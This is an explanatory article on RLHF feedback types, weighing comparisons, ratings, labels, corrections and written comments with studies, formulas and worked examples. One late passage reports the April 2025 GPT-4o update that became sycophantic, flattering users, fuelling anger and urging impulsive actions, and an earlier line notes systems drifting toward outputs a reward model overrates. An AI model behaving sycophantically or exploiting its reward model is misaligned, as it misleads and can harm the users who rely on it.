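# The Tradeoff Between Richness and Efficiency in Human Feedback for RLHF

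## What kinds of feedback does RLHF use, and what is the tradeoff between them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where people can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but nobody can write down a formula for it. The people who give feedback, called annotators, may pick the better of two outputs, score one, correct it or write a comment on it. The forms of feedback that convey more about what the annotator wants usually take more work to give or are harder to learn from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls this tradeoff a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

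### From judgments to a trained system

RLHF has three steps, which developers often repeat. First, they sample outputs from the system and ask annotators to judge them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Second, the developers train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict the annotators' judgments. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the original system so that its outputs score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting point. Without the penalty, the system tends to drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

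In that last step, the annotators' judgments affect the system only through the single number the reward model outputs, so their feedback has to be in a form that can be used to fit a numerical score.

For comparisons, the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one output. If outputs A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

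$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably a person's choices follow their true preferences. If β = 1 and the rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. With the same rewards, the chance rises to 95% at β = 3 and falls to 55%, close to chance, at β = 0.2. For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so at β = 1, rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

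Fitting the reward model means working backwards from annotators' choices to the rewards. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example with β = 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising answer changes the rewards more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the method, also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they still make some mistakes even when one option is far better.

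### The feedback types and their weaknesses

Suppose a newspaper article reports that a city council has postponed a new bridge until 2027 because the estimated cost rose. The system summarizes the article as "The council has cancelled the new bridge." An annotator could respond in any of these ways.

| Type | The annotator's response | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The other summary is better." | An ordered pair |
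| Rating | "4 out of 10." | A number |
| Label | Ticks "factual error" on a list | A category, turned into a number |
| Correction | Edits it to "The council has postponed the new bridge until 2027 because costs rose." | A pair: the edited version above the original |
| Demonstration | Writes a summary from scratch | A pair: the demonstration above a weaker output |
| Language feedback | "It's delayed, not cancelled, and the reason is missing." | Nothing, until someone translates the comment into a score or a pair |

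Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula for all the pairs. For ratings, it usually uses regression, which reduces the squared difference between the predicted and given scores. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) built reward models this way for simulated robots and driving tasks. When they paired demonstrations with weaker examples, they found that random behaviour worked best as the weaker example.

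In a section of their survey on the limits of feedback types, Casper and colleagues write that "RLHF suffers from a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types." Richness is how much a learner can infer from one piece of feedback about what the person wants. Efficiency is how little time, effort and skill it takes to collect that feedback. Casper and colleagues identify a weakness in each type.

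Comparisons require the least work from the annotator, who only has to say which output is better. They do not record how much better it is. Casper and colleagues add that a system trained on comparisons will favour outputs that usually look better over outputs that are better on average. Rankings of several outputs are also a form of comparison.

Ratings express strength of preference and apply to a single output. But annotators are often unsure how to put a number on success, so scoring takes more thought than comparing. Scores also vary more between annotators and shift with the order in which outputs appear. A coarse scale from "very bad" to "very good" is easier to fill in, but under some conditions a model can learn the reverse of the true ranking from it.

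With labels, the annotator picks a category from a list, which takes little effort. Developers can map the categories to numbers and fit the reward model by regression, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes as one option. But the list may not cover the annotator's main objection. Suppose the form for the bridge summary offers "accurate", "inaccurate" and "off topic", and the annotator objects most to the missing reason. The annotator ticks "inaccurate", so the reward model gets no information about the omission.

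The survey calls this choice set misspecification, meaning that the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing among. The term comes from Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They illustrate it with a shopper who notices only the expensive pack of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Their experiments used simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds, not labels. The median loss in performance was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried, but in the worst kind the loss could be ten times the largest seen in milder kinds. If labels behave similarly, a wrong list of options will often do no harm but occasionally do a lot.

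A correction shows the learner what a better output looks like, but the annotator has to be able to produce one. Casper and colleagues describe corrections as relatively high in effort and dependent on the annotator's skill. In the bridge case, the annotator has to go back to the article, find the date and the reason, and rewrite the sentence. Demonstrations require at least as much of the annotator. The survey does not include them in its list of feedback types, and it counts avoiding them as an advantage of RLHF, since judging an output is often easier than producing a good one.

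A written comment can convey the most information. The one in the table identifies two faults and explains how to fix the first. But comments are hard to capture in a reward model, according to the survey, because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. As of 2023, techniques for capturing them had not been applied to large language models. Other methods train a system on comments without a reward model, but the survey doesn't count those as RLHF.

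### What "fundamental" means here

Casper and colleagues sort RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. A tractable problem is one that better methodology could reasonably address within RLHF. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF". (The paper goes on to say that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", an evident slip for "could not", since its next sentence advises avoiding RLHF or compensating for them with other safety measures.)

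The authors use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They allow that better practice can alleviate many of the problems they call fundamental, and they describe the distinction as soft. An appendix marks several of their classifications as marginal, but not that of the tradeoff. They justify this classification only by saying that the tradeoff is unavoidable in practice because "richer annotations require more effort". Their section on feedback types surveys other people's work without taking new measurements, and it gives no times, costs or estimates of how much any type conveys.

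### Three quantities in one word

The tradeoff involves three things: how much information a judgment carries, how much effort it takes to give, and how hard it is to learn from. A kind of feedback can do well on one and badly on another. Corrections take the annotator a lot of effort but are easy to learn from, because the learner handles them as ordinary pairs. Almost all the problems the survey raises with comments concern learning from them rather than the annotator's time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that feedback on each step of a system's behaviour is much easier to learn from than feedback on a whole episode, but often tedious to give. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly sorts the qualities of good feedback into human-centred, interface-centred and model-centred ones.

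A language model that interprets written comments well would make them easier to learn from, but people would still need as much time to write them.

Information is the only one of the three that simple arithmetic can bound. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a judgment with n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits. So a comparison carries at most 1 bit and a ten-point rating at most 3.32. Four outputs can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 4.58 bits. The ranking yields six pairwise comparisons but fewer than six bits, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A free-form comment has no such fixed limit.

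These are ceilings, and annotators make mistakes. Suppose the two answers to a comparison are equally likely beforehand and the annotator is right with probability p. The information gain, meaning the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty, is then

$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This comes to 0.19 bits at p = 0.75, less than a fifth of the maximum, and 0.53 bits at p = 0.9. An answer provides less information when it is more predictable. If the learner already gives one output a 90% chance of being better, the annotator who is right 75% of the time adds only 0.07 bits.

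A rough estimate from agreement rates puts 75% accuracy at the low end of the plausible range for annotators. Developers rarely know how often annotators are right, but they do report how often annotators agree. The rate was about 73% for InstructGPT, and Casper and colleagues collect figures from 63% to 77% across three projects. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators erred independently, those figures would mean that annotators are right between about 75% and 87% of the time, which gives roughly 0.2 to 0.43 bits per comparison. This conversion is crude, because some disagreement reflects different tastes rather than errors.

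Ratings lose information in the same way. If an annotator's score for the same summary varies randomly among three neighbouring numbers, the maximum falls from 3.32 bits to 1.74. A higher maximum is therefore weak evidence that a learner will learn more from one type of feedback than from another.

Knowing which answer a person prefers does not fully show what the person wants. Someone may prefer one summary to another for its accuracy, completeness or style, and the comparison does not record which. Kaufmann and colleagues link the small amount of information in each comparison to a known failure of reward models, which can attribute a preference to the wrong feature.

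When a person corrects a response, we already know that the edited version should rank above the original, so the ranking carries no information. The learner can learn only from the edited text.

### Why comparisons became the default

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for using comparisons instead of scores. The first is that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, which the paper reports from experience, without a figure. The second comes from an experiment in which a program supplied exact feedback in place of people. On simulated robots, reward models that predicted comparisons worked much better than ones that predicted scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

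Later developers chose comparisons for practical reasons. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which sped up the collection of comparisons. Annotators preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Meta collected over a million binary comparisons for its Llama 2 model, and *Llama 2* (2023) says that Meta chose this format mainly to maximise the variety of prompts. These results don't show that comparisons are the best use of an annotator's time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and suggested edits and written critiques as alternatives.

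Current practice is more mixed, at least in what developers collect, though they sometimes discard part of the richer feedback before training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and could then edit the preferred response. Meta trained only on the pairs in the top two levels. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book that covers practice up to 2026, reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as supplementary data. In Anthropic's early work, annotators used an eight-point preference scale, which the developers reduced to a binary signal for the reward model.

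Written feedback has also been collected on a large scale. More than 7,000 annotators contributed to the *HelpSteer3* (2025) dataset, where some people commented on responses and separate groups edited the responses to match the comments. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (written lists of grading criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where no program can check an answer.

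AI systems now do some of the judging too. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled pairs using nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, legal annotators write the rubrics, a model scores answers to the open-ended questions, and people check the resulting preferences. One reason to use AI feedback is the cost of human preference data, for which Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small.

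Developers of the leading models do not disclose how much human feedback they still use, or which types. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons with its 2022 work, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figures for how much feedback Anthropic collected later.

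## What does a comparison leave out, and do ratings recover it?

A comparison records which output is better but not by how much, and the missing information can lead a learner to the wrong option. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1 to the annotator. Option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the annotator overlooks its merits and judges it worth 0. B averages 4 on the annotator's own judgments, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

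With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60% win rate into a reward for A that is 0.41 higher than B's, so reinforcement learning pushes the system towards A. The comparisons would be the same even if B were worth 1,000 in its good cases, but the ratings would change. In the original example, ratings average 1 for A and 4 for B, so a reward model trained by regression would learn to predict those averages and favor B.

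### When the majority picks the worse option

The example assumes that the annotator always picks the option that seems better. Suppose instead that the annotator makes mistakes as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, with β = 1. When B seems worth 10, the gap is wide and the annotator almost never picks A. When B seems worth 0, the gap is only 1, and the annotator picks B by mistake 27% of the time. B now wins 56% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks the two options correctly. The mistakes help because their rate depends on preference strength, with fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. An annotator who makes fewer mistakes overall can therefore produce a worse ranking, and in this example A regains its majority once β exceeds about 1.6.

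The same problem arises when the cases are different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their comparisons train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer students a great deal. Siththaranjan et al. use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Regression on people's actual utilities recovers the average utility instead.

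Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. In their model each user has utilities between 0 and 1, follows the Bradley-Terry formula and gives one comparison, and the number of users is unlimited. Even then, no learning method can guarantee the best achievable average utility. In the worst case, the best average is larger than the one the method achieves by a factor of at least

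$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This factor is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. Gölz and colleagues identify another method that reaches the limit, so part of RLHF's worst-case loss comes from how it uses comparisons.

Ratings recover the average only if they are proportional to what the outputs are worth. Suppose A is worth 1 on average, while B is worth 10 in 15% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.5. If the rating scale stops at 5, B's ratings average 0.75 and A looks better. Ratings also leave out merits that the annotator overlooked.

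### Choosing between whole models

Training may improve a model's answers to some prompts at the expense of its answers to others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that, given such tradeoffs, no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

Two models and two prompts are enough for the proof. Suppose the first model answers a medical question more accurately, and the second writes a better cover letter. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the letter. They would give identical comparisons, so any algorithm would return the same model to both, and one of them would get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on those too.

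The theorem assumes that each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt and records the developer's preference without error. It concerns one developer's preferences, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between people. It also requires that no available model give the better answer to both prompts, because comparisons would be enough to find such a model. The theorem rules out only an algorithm that succeeds in every case, so it doesn't show how often comparisons fail in practice.

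Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue instead that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because it is used to identify the good ones. That is true if the system can produce the top-ranked response to every prompt. But RLHF usually penalizes the system for moving away from its starting point, which keeps it from making every improvement at once. The sizes of the reward gaps then affect which improvements it makes. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts between improvements while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the 100 test prompts they tracked ended up higher than at the start. This suggests that conflicts are common, although a higher loss on a pair doesn't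 always mean a worse answer.

A different kind of comparison avoids the theorem. If we ask the two developers which improvement matters more, the medical one or the one to the letter, they give different answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this question. The labeller sees two pairs of responses and says which contains the stronger preference, without giving a number. With GPT-4.1-mini as the labeller, the resulting model beat one trained by plain DPO in 62% of cases, according to a separate reward model. A model trained on numerical score differences beat the same baseline in 57%. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably annotators could answer such questions, each of which would require them to read four responses.

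### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the other. Money is useful here because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 need not be five times as good as one rated 1. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgments. One high amount was for a question about data structures, where the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One low amount was for a pair of correct explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which was a little more formal.

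The annotators said that stating a price made each judgment about 6–10% slower than a comparison alone. The figure is anecdotal, but a small increase is plausible because the annotator has already read both responses. The prices were also hypothetical. To put the annotators on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's prices by the standard deviation of that person's prices. That removes differences in how freely people spend, but it would also hide real differences in how much they cared.

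In each of three experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared plain DPO with a version that fits numbers measuring how much better one response is than the other. The numbers were stated prices in the first and third experiments and simulated scores in the second.

In the first, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model was better overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on prices selected the preferred model 92% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that people can report preference strength usefully, though it also shows that comparisons usually found the better model without that information.

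In the second experiment, an existing reward model scored the outputs. One method was trained on the exact difference between two outputs' scores, and the other only on which output scored higher. Training on the differences gave a 50% higher average reward. The paper concludes that preference strength would be worth collecting even if it meant getting a tenth as many judgments. But the simulated scores contained no human error, so the experiment can't support that conclusion for human feedback.

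In the third experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real prices. On new pairs, it favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for a version trained without prices, both barely better than chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by its price, the gap grew to 56.7% against 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against GPT-4's, the version trained on prices won 5.9% of contests and the other won 3.8%. The version trained on plain comparisons did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. That fits the method's purpose of giving less weight to differences that people value little, but whether this is an improvement depends on whether the prices reflect what matters.

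### People compare more accurately than they score

The argument for ratings so far has mostly taken the numbers at face value. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the general argument that ratings must be at least as informative as comparisons, since anyone with two ratings can work out which is higher. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each one to give either numbers or comparisons. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

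| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, numbers | Time, comparisons | Time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
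| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons were more accurate and faster in every task. For distances between cities, the order implied by people's numbers was wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher, so the general argument fails. Part of the difference in speed may come from having fewer questions to answer, because the times cover a whole task and the comparison version grouped the questions into pairs. Only the taglines and search results called for opinions like those in RLHF. These had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between people, and comparisons had only a small advantage.

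A more accurate comparison still conveys less than an accurate number, since it can carry at most one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore also worked out how well each format recovers the underlying scores. In their model every item has one true score, and people's judgments vary around it with random, bell-shaped noise. With d items and n numerical judgments, the best possible average squared error per item is

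$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

where σ is the size of the noise. For comparisons the error has the same form, with the comparison noise in place of σ and a constant in front. Twice as many judgments will halve the error in both formats, so collecting more data doesn't change which one is better. That depends on how noisy comparisons are relative to numbers. The theorem doesn't say exactly where the balance tips, because its upper and lower limits on the constant differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The authors advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers.

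They also estimated the true scores in three of the tasks from five people's answers. For distances, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from numerical answers (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also did better on piano notes, while numerical answers did very slightly better on spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358).

These results are consistent with the example of A and B, because Shah and colleagues' model excludes cases like it. When judgments vary evenly around one true score, the option that wins most comparisons also has the higher average, and the size of its majority indicates how much higher. But B often has no value and sometimes has a lot, and comparisons are most misleading when value is that uneven.

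### Both formats on the same outputs

Language model developers long lacked a fair test of ratings against comparisons, because datasets contained only one or the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, provided one in October 2024. Annotators rated two responses on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and explained why in writing. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on different parts of this feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to pick the better of two responses.

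| Feedback used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a wider reward gap required for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with an extra adjustment to the model's weights | 94.1 |
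| Written justifications and the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, learned as text | 90.0 |

Ratings beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but most of that lead disappeared when the comparisons included the strength of each preference. The gain depended on how training used the strength. Requiring a wider reward gap for stronger preferences gained nothing, while counting a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one gained 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it.

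Ratings and comparisons also captured different information. When annotators had given two responses the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference too fine for a five-point scale to register. This may be why the best model used both formats.

Models that learned to write out a human-style explanation before naming the better response scored 1.9 points lower than models that learned to name it directly. The researchers suggest that a model can work out why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They had only about 6,600 training examples, with free-form explanations, and they warn that other data could give a different result.

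Annotators had trouble agreeing on the strength of their preferences. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, discarded pairs on which even those differed widely, and dropped pairs with no clear winner. The helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.791. The higher figure for preferences is weak evidence that people agree more about them, because the filtering removed much of the disagreement.

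A later test found less benefit from asking people how strong their preferences are. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give wider gaps to stronger preferences, and tried several signs of strength. Four crowdworkers had judged each pair in their dataset and marked their preference as slight or clear. These labels improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because the workers were also filling in other questions. Agreement among the four workers improved the score by 3.0 points and let the model match ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring it requires paying for four judgments of each pair.

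Agreement also measures how clear a difference is, which isn't the same as how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry training would treat the two improvements as equally large. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't detect this fault because they only check whether the better response gets the higher score, so a reward model could do well on them and still sacrifice medical accuracy for correct spelling.

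### The cheapest feedback

Ratings and comparisons from paid annotators are expensive, but users give some feedback for free. ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response, which is in effect a rating with two values. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

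OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said it believed the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

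How much the clicks contributed is uncertain. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and gave no results for the update without the clicks.

It is also unclear whether richer feedback from the same users would have prevented the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as well as their clicks. These results were positive too. A person who enjoys flattery may well choose the flattering response in a comparison, or give it nine out of ten. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released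 the model because users seemed to like it. It later called that decision wrong and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

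## Do corrections and written comments repay the extra work?

When developers turn a correction into a pair, they keep the original and edited versions but not why the annotator made the edits. In the bridge example, the annotator replaced a false verb, added a date and a reason, and lengthened the summary from seven words to twelve. A reward model could learn from this pair to prefer accurate summaries or merely longer ones.

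The pair also doesn't record whether the edited version is good. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on the same edit: using the pair, training the model to imitate the edited text, and counting the changes and treating the count as a penalty on the original. Imitation works well if users keep editing until the text is good, but some stop while it is still poor. The pair is safer then, because it implies only that the edit was an improvement. The penalty measures how bad the original was without showing what would be better.

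To apply the Bradley-Terry formula to edits, Misra and colleagues have to assume that if an ideal model would write version B, say, nine times as often as version A, users are nine times as likely to change A into B as B into A. Under assumptions like this, they proved that the best of the three methods depends on the user, the data and the model. In tests with simulated users, they did better by training a model with each method and switching between the models according to how much users edited each model's outputs.

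### Correcting descriptions of images

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested corrections on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, describing things the image doesn't show. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of the model's responses, which averaged 64 words and needed two or three corrections each.

The paper's headline result is a 34.8% relative cut in the hallucination rate, but this covers only hallucinated objects. The share of responses containing them fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, and about half of that second drop came from extra training on an existing set of questions about images, not from the corrections. The test used only 146 prompts.

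Yu and colleagues then trained the same model on 2,200 rankings from another project, and found that about 200 corrections achieved a similar hallucination rate. At that ratio, corrections save time if each takes less than eleven times as long as a ranking. This ratio probably overstates the advantage of corrections, though, because annotators had corrected this model's own mistakes, while the other project had collected its rankings for a different model. When Yu and colleagues used their corrections to train a different model, LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. They later used the same approach to build a stronger model, OmniLMM-12B. On another benchmark, 4.5% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinations, compared with 7.5% for the original RLHF-V model.

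They also tried to make use of which words the annotator had changed. Plain DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of all its words. Their version gives the changed words five times the weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n_u + 5n_c}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p + 5\sum_{\text{changed}} \log p\right]$$

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each word, and n_u and n_c are the numbers of unchanged and changed words. In a response with 50 unchanged words and 10 changed ones, the weighting raises the changed words' share of the total from a sixth to a half. The weighting made little difference to the results, with 55.5% of responses flawed compared with 57.5% for plain DPO, a gap of three responses. The two versions of a response differ only where the annotator edited, so an ordinary pair already shows where the edits are.

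### Marking errors without comparing

An annotator can also mark where an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers check paragraph-length answers to factual questions for irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the system received a score for factual accuracy after every sentence, so a false sentence lowered the reward at the point where it occurred.

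Marking one answer and rewriting it to fix its errors took about six minutes, so marking alone may be quicker. Comparing four answers to the same question, which gives six pairs, took about as long, and either task paid $1.65. Writing an answer from scratch had taken about 15 minutes in an earlier project.

Both kinds of feedback took the same time per question, so the study compares them at roughly equal cost, which is rare in this field. The system trained on marked errors made fewer errors of all three kinds than the one trained on comparisons, in both automatic and human evaluations. However, the test favoured marking because it counted the same kinds of error the reward models had learned to detect. Workers also agreed more about the marked errors than about comparisons, but they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The researchers therefore recorded only which sentence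 or clause contained each error.

A second experiment isolated the effect of knowing where a fault is. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. Scoring each whole text reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130. Scoring after every sentence with the same classifier reduced it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text.

### Turning comments into examples

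A reward model can't train on a comment directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, avoided the problem with a method called imitation learning from language feedback, which they tested on summaries of Reddit posts. It has four steps:

1. An annotator reads a summary written by a model and comments on its most important shortcoming.
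2. A language model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new versions.
3. The same model judges whether each version incorporates the comment, and the developers keep the version with the highest average probability of "Yes" across five phrasings of the question.
4. The developers train a model to produce that version from the post alone.

In the bridge example, a model would use the comment "It's delayed, not cancelled, and the reason is missing" to write five new versions of the summary, one of which would become a training example. The final model learns only from the rewritten text, so the method depends on the rewriting model's ability to follow comments, which few models could do in 2023. In a preliminary test, models had to remove up to three named words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 produced exactly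 the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, did so 8.2% of the time.

The main experiment used 5,000 training samples, each with a comparison, a comment and an ideal summary written by the same annotator. The data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. Evaluators compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Feedback used for training | Preferred to the human-written summary |
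|---|---|
| Ideal summaries, imitated directly | 35.4% |
| Comments | 36.0% |
| Comparisons | 45.1% |
| Comments and comparisons | 50.8% |

With comparisons and written comments together, the model roughly matched human writers. But comparisons alone did better than comments alone and took much less of the annotators' time. This is partly because the two methods using comparisons generated 64 summaries for each post and used a reward model to choose the best, while the others generated only one.

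The comments also account for less of the improvement than the combined result suggests. When the researchers asked a model to improve its summary without a comment, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With a comment the figure rose to 63.9%, and choosing among five versions raised it to 69.1%. The comments did help the model fix the summary's most important shortcoming, raising the success rate from 30.8% to 49.6%. Length may explain some of the remaining improvement, because choosing the longest of the five versions worked better than asking the model to choose.

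The quality of the comments probably matters too. In an earlier version of this work, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote 100 comments themselves, each meant to explain how a summary could be improved. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time. With 100 comments from hired annotators, the 2023 method reached only 19.6%, less than an existing model achieved without any of this training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 model was compared with summaries by Reddit users, which were much weaker than the human-written summaries in the later experiment.

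### How long a comment takes

Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write that annotators take only three times as long to comment as to compare. Their source is the 2023 experiment, where an appendix gives average times of 61.5 seconds for a comparison, 182.5 for a comment and 195.5 for an ideal summary. The ratio is right for that task, but it comes from a development set of 200 posts. The averages also exclude times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes, and dropping very quick comparisons and very slow comments would understate the ratio. The order of the tasks may have had the same effect, since the instructions list the comparison first and annotators had already studied the post when they wrote the comment.

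Chaudhari and colleagues also cite this work as showing that comments are more effective than comparisons for summarisation, but the win rates above suggest the opposite.

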